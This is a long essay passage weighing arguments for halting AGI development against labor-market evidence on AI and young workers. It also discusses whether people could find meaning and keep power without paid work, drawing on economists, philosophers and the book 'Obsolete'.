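Lovely would have work on AGI resume only with public support and evidence of safety, which would reverse the burden of proof. He told Complex Systems that the companies currently ask for forgiveness rather than permission. He does not think every existing industry should necessarily continue. He wondered whether social media is worth having, then gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of products with inherent harms. He said it would not be crazy for a society to regulate such an industry or to more or less prohibit it.

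Lovely would keep other kinds of AI and regulate them. Drawing on a book by Mark MacCarthy, he argues that for almost 150 years the United States usually created an expert agency when an important new industry appeared, as it did for railroads, radio and drugs. Software was an exception because it arrived in the 1970s, just as deregulation was beginning. McKenzie replied that Washington may no longer have the expertise, and that many people who want to regulate technology companies are mainly looking for "hammers to hit them with". Lovely answered that the politicians who regulated nuclear power did not understand fission very well either, yet the industry became very safe. McKenzie thinks society nearly abandoned nuclear power because of a few accidents, and that this did great harm. They could both be right, which makes nuclear power an awkward model for Lovely, because rules strict enough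 to make a technology safe can also prevent people from using it.

Lovely's favorite example of AI worth keeping is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and is too narrow to replace a worker such as a bookkeeper. But he also praised Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst who used Claude Code to build a public database of US labor relations board decisions, which workers can use when they organize. Claude Code is a general-purpose programming tool made by Anthropic, one of the companies that Lovely places in the Obsoleting Project. A ban on the project would therefore have to distinguish the model Bruenig used from the next, more capable one, which is much harder than distinguishing AlphaFold from AGI.

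### The Nuclear Freeze as a precedent

Lovely says he had to convince himself that anyone could stop a project this large, and that the history of the Nuclear Freeze helped. The Freeze was an American campaign of the early 1980s that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists persuaded 177 towns in Vermont to vote for it, according to The Progressive's *Where is the Protest* (2024), and a million people joined a disarmament rally in New York on June 12, 1982. Ronald Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms treaty his predecessors signed. Waging Nonviolence's *Mass mobilization stopped nuclear war* (2017) credits the Freeze and similar campaigns overseas with making him retreat, and treats his statement that a nuclear war "can never be won and must never be fought" as an attempt to head off the movement.

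Reagan's White House did worry about the freeze campaign, but the campaign never got its freeze. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, nonbinding resolution in 1983, the Senate rejected one, and American missiles arrived in Western Europe later that year. In 1987 Reagan signed a treaty to remove them, but by then the Soviet leader was Mikhail Gorbachev, who badly wanted to cut arms spending. The episode is good evidence that a mass movement can push a hostile president toward negotiation, but much weaker evidence that it can halt a technology.

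Lovely's own account of the race also makes the comparison difficult. Governments bought nuclear weapons, and private employers could not use them to cut labor costs. AI companies have customers and investors who would lose a great deal of money if the work stopped. But the Freeze asked governments to limit weapons they already had and relied on, whereas Lovely is asking companies not to finish building something. That may be easier, provided people act before the machine exists and much of the economy depends on it.

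Opponents of stopping often object that rivals would carry on. If the United States stopped alone, China could take the lead, and if one company stopped, its competitors would hire its researchers. The Freeze answered this objection by asking both superpowers to stop together, and Lovely needs the same answer. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that also calls for hard global limits on AI, says that these would require international cooperation "but less than one might think". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI, with more outside observers. Amodei wants to manage the race rather than stop it, but a stop would also need outside observers. Inspectors would have to be able to tell what a data center was doing, which is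 harder than counting missiles. Until they can, the objection about rivals is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against trying to negotiate.

The other objection is that stopping would deprive people of AI's benefits. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and accelerationist, has claimed that every delay means deaths that medical breakthroughs could have prevented. McKenzie made a milder version of the point, that nobody abandoned medicine because of thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects. Lovely replies that we should build more systems like AlphaFold, and *Keep the Future Human* similarly expects limited AI to greatly benefit medicine and research. This would recover some of the lost benefits, but probably not all, since a machine that could do any researcher's job would presumably find some cures that narrow tools would miss. For most people, a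 pause would only postpone those cures, but a cure that comes ten years late is no use to someone who is already dying. Lovely has to argue that the danger justifies that loss, and his case is stronger if the danger is extinction than if it is unemployment, which governments could partly offset with money.

### A false choice between machines and humans?

Some critics reject Lovely's framing. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, names him as one of the "prophets" who have turned the debate into a choice between machines and humans, with Amodei on the other side. It calls this binary misleading because AI is already in wide use and its meaning will depend on the uses that people design, and it concludes that "we are still driving the story." Lovely would agree that people control how AI develops, but he objects that very few of them do, which the Hoover Institution's "we" obscures.

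Critics on the left make a different objection. Jacobin's *The Problem With AI Is About Power, Not Technology* (2024) argues that AI is degrading human labor rather than abolishing it, because employers use it to break jobs up into less skilled ones. The technology journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, likewise sees a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new machines as leverage, rather than a technological revolution (Bateman and Merchant 2026, *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*). This view fits Lovely's history of Babbage well. It conflicts with his forecast, but interviews with today's workers can show only how employers use today's machines, and employers who use AI to weaken their staff now may still replace them later.

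The economist Daron Acemoglu comes closest to offering a third option. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticized the dominant vision of autonomous systems that outperform people, warning that it tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. They recommended AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation. Lovely also wants different AI, and Acemoglu has endorsed his book. The choice between replacing people and helping them is real, but it may not last, because an assistant that gets better every year can become a replacement without anyone deciding to build one.

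Reviewers have mostly been kind to *Obsolete*. Publishers Weekly called it "a disquieting debut", Marina Bolotnikova of Vox praised Lovely for rising above the "warring tribes" of the AI debate, and Gregory Conti called it "easily the most important book in the world right now". These quotes come from Lovely's own website, so they are a favorable selection. Christopher Webb's longer review in Jacobin is also favorable, though the magazine has published Lovely for years and ran the extract from his book. Webb thinks that Lovely dismantles the other camps' arguments very successfully in most cases. He also observes that Lovely looks at obsolescence from above, as a problem of political economy, rather than from the point of view of workers.

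## Where the two arguments part, and the evidence on jobs, meaning and power

Danaher worries mainly about meaning and Lovely about income and power, but neither worry is urgent unless machines really are replacing workers.

### Are machines replacing human labor?

The strongest evidence that people are already losing jobs to AI comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at a fixed set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Then they compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

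Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11 percent in the exposed jobs and grew by about 10 percent in the others. If the exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would have employed 110 young workers at the end for every 100 at the start. They employed 89, which is 19 percent fewer. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

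An older figure of 16 percent was, like the 19 percent, a relative decline, and it described the position in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. A caption to Jacobin's extract from Lovely's book misreports it as a fall in young people's employment in the most exposed fields "in just over a year". Brynjolfsson and colleagues had adjusted the 16 percent for changes that affected whole firms, but they now prefer the simpler comparison. By that measure the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has since widened.

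This is far from a general replacement of human labor. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 percent. Young workers lost ground mainly because employers hired fewer of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The change appeared in employment, not in base pay. Lovely expects wages to collapse, but his forecast concerns machines that can do the whole job.

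It is also not certain that AI is responsible. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how earnings and hours had changed for chatbot users and similar non-users since ChatGPT arrived. The average difference was close to zero, and they could rule out anything larger than 2 percent. Employment of young people in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not drive the decline. One would expect job losses to appear there first if chatbots were the cause.

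The Danish records end in December 2024, however, and the comparison could miss some effects even before then. An employer that has not adopted AI may stop hiring because it expects to adopt it soon, or because it is losing customers to a rival that already has. Hiring would then look equally weak at workplaces that have adopted AI and at those that have not.

Another reason for doubt is the timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk in jobs exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and then leveled off. It followed the Federal Reserve's interest rate so closely that, once they accounted for interest rates, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

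Someone who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so these records miss many of the young people in the Stanford study. Frank and colleagues therefore also examined more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 onward were less likely than earlier graduates to enter exposed jobs, and again the gap opened before late 2022. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of the material that language models can handle spent less time looking for work. If AI had made their education worthless, one would expect them to have spent more.

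Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer the objection about interest rates in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of their results. They say that the position of exposed young workers had only returned to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has since fallen well below it. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But they acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it predates generative AI, and that it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

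Both groups may be partly right. Higher interest rates could have started the decline and AI could have prolonged it. Danish-style records for 2025 and 2026 would help settle this by showing whether heavy users of the newer models hire fewer beginners than similar employers do. If the gap closes when hiring in general recovers, AI will seem a much less likely cause.

AI models are improving far faster than employment is changing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now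 reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

A 27-hour horizon does not by itself let an employer dismiss workers whose assignments take less than 27 hours, because the model still fails half the time on tasks of that length. Unless the employer can cheaply tell which results are wrong, he has to pay someone to check them. Many jobs also include work that nobody can check automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

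Employers may also use the time that AI saves to get more work done with the same staff. In the Danish survey, 85 percent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that technology reorganizes work well before it changes pay or hours. If so, stable employment today is only weak evidence that jobs are safe.

The economists Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that counting jobs misses much of what automation does, because automation can change the value of a worker's expertise without eliminating the job. They compare two American occupations that computers transformed. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, such as filing and basic arithmetic, and left the difficult ones. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so employment fell by 32 percent and wages rose by 39 percent. For inventory clerks,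 software took over the difficult tasks, such as tracking stock and working out prices. Employment rose by 175 percent and wages fell by 13 percent because more people could do the work that was left.

The same tool can therefore help one worker and harm another. Autor and Thompson expect AI to relieve senior programmers of routine coding, which is inexpert work for them, and let them concentrate on design. Routine coding is the expertise junior programmers are paid for, so the theory predicts lower pay for them but possibly more jobs, as people without deep technical skills enter the field. So far the Stanford data show nearly the reverse for young workers in exposed occupations, with fewer jobs and little change in pay. Perhaps employers find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to offer them lower pay.

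Autor and Thompson are "highly confident" that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050. Their view would be consistent with Danaher's long-term forecast and with Lovely's claim that the Obsoleting Project might work, but it is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that general replacement has already begun.

### Can people find elsewhere the meaning that work gave them?

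Danaher claims that people can get whatever work gives them from other activities, and often from better ones. In his 2026 article, Scripter separates the modest claim that other sources of meaning exist from the bolder claim that they are better because they lack the hierarchies and limited autonomy of paid jobs. Susskind, the economist who foresees a world without enough work, agrees with much of this. He calls work "the new opium" and suggests that people find meaning in it largely because they spend so much of their lives working.

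Scripter accepts that the link between work and meaning depends on circumstances, but uses this point against Danaher. He argues that we therefore have to consider the society in which people would actually lose their jobs, which revolves around work. A job also gives people the colleagues, equipment and organization they need to contribute. An engineer who loses her job can't build a bridge by herself, however much free time she has.

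Santiago Mejia, whose 2023 paper Scripter discusses, argues that work structures the rest of life and shapes people's idea of an admirable one. School prepares children for jobs, weekends are a break from them, and retirement follows them. Mejia draws on the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow, a Native American nation whose idea of living well centered on hunting buffalo and fighting rival tribes. After they moved to a reservation, they could do neither. Individuals could not simply replace these with other activities, because their standards for a good life no longer applied to anything they could do. Mejia thinks mass unemployment could cause a similar "cultural crisis of intelligibility".

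Scripter finds this incomplete, since a laid-off economist might understand why she lost her job and still feel that her life has become worse. He adds that meaning is "thick", by which he means that a person builds it up over her life. Someone who has spent 30 years becoming a good translator might join a choir and love it, but the choir would not continue what she had spent those years on. He therefore thinks that new sources of meaning, even excellent ones, cannot simply make up for the old.

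Scripter's argument is persuasive about people who already have careers, but it does not refute Danaher's view of the long run. Scripter limits it to the period of transition and accepts that the harm may not arise in a world where nobody has worked for a long time. A child who grew up there would have no career to lose. The argument is still a problem for Danaher because he wants to hasten the end of work. The faster work ends, the more people will lose their careers halfway through, so even someone who shares his hopes for a world without work has a reason to go slowly.

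The evidence on the effects of losing work is grim, but it is hard to apply to Danaher's claim. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who linked the loss of working-class jobs in the United States to "deaths of despair". They blamed the deaths more on the loss of marriage, community and self-respect than on the loss of money. But those workers lost their jobs in a country that still judged people by their jobs, and many also became poorer. A better test would be to follow people who lost their jobs but kept their incomes, in a place where most of their neighbors had too.

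People may keep their jobs but lose some of the meaning they find in them. The economist Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who care both about producing something useful and about the difference their own performance makes. A machine that could do the task reduces the difference the worker makes, even if nobody uses it, but leaves the usefulness of the work unchanged. The achievement gap, by contrast, arises when the machine actually does the work.

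A made-up example shows how this could also lead to people losing their jobs. Suppose an archivist would want $30 an hour for a job in which she made no difference, but accepts $25 because the records would be a mess without her. A machine that does the job for $28 an hour is more expensive than she is. But once it is available, she knows that the archive could manage without her, so she wants $30. The machine is now the cheaper option, though neither its price nor its performance has changed. If a contract fixes her pay at $25, she may stay and bear the loss herself.

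Most workers can already be replaced by other people, but being replaceable by a cheap machine is different. A teacher can find her work meaningful even though she knows the school could hire someone else, because the other teacher would have to leave another class or job, and the world would still be short of one teacher. A cheap machine that could teach any number of classes would leave no such shortage. Surveys and experiments could test whether people would care about this as much as they do in the model. The software engineer whose colleagues keep mentioning Claude evidently minds being interchangeable.

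Gans also shows that an invention can be profitable even when it makes people worse off overall, because its developer does not have to compensate people for all the meaning they lose. Lovely could use this result, since it implies that companies can have a financial reason to cause the harm that worries Danaher.

### Would people who are not needed keep income and power?

Danaher set this question aside in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), his paper on severance, to concentrate on meaning. That was reasonable, but his virtual utopia depends on a good answer to it, because its inhabitants would need an income every year from people who did not need them.

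Lovely considers ownership decisive. He points out in Jacobin that the world's most valuable companies of recent decades were worth between $3.5 million and $30 million per employee. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, is worth more than $100 million per employee, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are worth between $140 million and $167 million. If machines did all the work, the owners of such companies could become enormously rich while employing almost nobody.

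These figures show how few people a very valuable company now needs on its own payroll, but they leave out other workers it depends on, such as the people who manufacture Nvidia's chips. A company's market value also reflects what investors hope it will earn, and they may be wrong. Autor and Thompson estimate that labor as a whole still receives roughly 60 percent of the value that industrialized economies produce, a much larger share than these companies' figures might suggest.

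If that share collapsed, people could lose power as well as income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) explain how. Both start from the idea that powerful institutions treat people well partly because they need them.

Like employers who can ignore strikes, governments could come to need people less. As wages shrink, governments collect less tax from workers and rely more on the companies that own the machines. This gives them more reason to please those companies and less reason to pay for schools and hospitals, which today help produce skilled, healthy taxpayers. Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds, and officials can delay or leak a plan they think is wrong. A government with automated soldiers and clerks would have much less to fear from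 its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without a machine rebellion or a plot. Employers and ministries might each replace people simply because machines were cheaper, and the losses would reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could use their wealth to influence laws, and workers would have less money and leverage to resist.

Drago and Laine compare the danger to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people because they can live off oil instead of taxes. Norway offers some hope, because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has used the money largely for the public's benefit. Strong institutions can evidently survive a government's sudden wealth. But Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show whether democracy can survive when the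 state needs hardly anyone.

Autor and Thompson fear that it might not survive for long. They reason more from legitimacy than from force. In the United States, they argue, politicians treat workers as contributors with a right to make claims on society, but often attach punitive conditions to help for working-age adults without jobs. If nearly everyone were out of work, the majority might lose its standing to make such claims. They think the crisis could come well before machines can do everything, if labor's share of income fell steeply over a decade or two.

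They would rather give everyone shares in productive assets from birth than rely on a basic income, which needs continuing political support. Shares would address Lovely's worry about ownership more directly than an annual payment would, and they would be harder to take away. But they could still be taken away, since property rights also depend on a government willing to enforce them.

For now, voters have power that does not come from their labor. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, and according to Capital B the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are good evidence that ordinary people can do something about the industry. However, opponents mostly complained about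 electricity bills, water and pollution rather than obsolescence, and a company that loses in one town can try to build in another.

The votes are weaker evidence about a future in which most people have no work, because the governments that must respect the results still depend on workers and their taxes. The argument that people lose their power along with their jobs would be much less convincing if labor's share of income fell sharply and governments still enforced votes that AI companies disliked.
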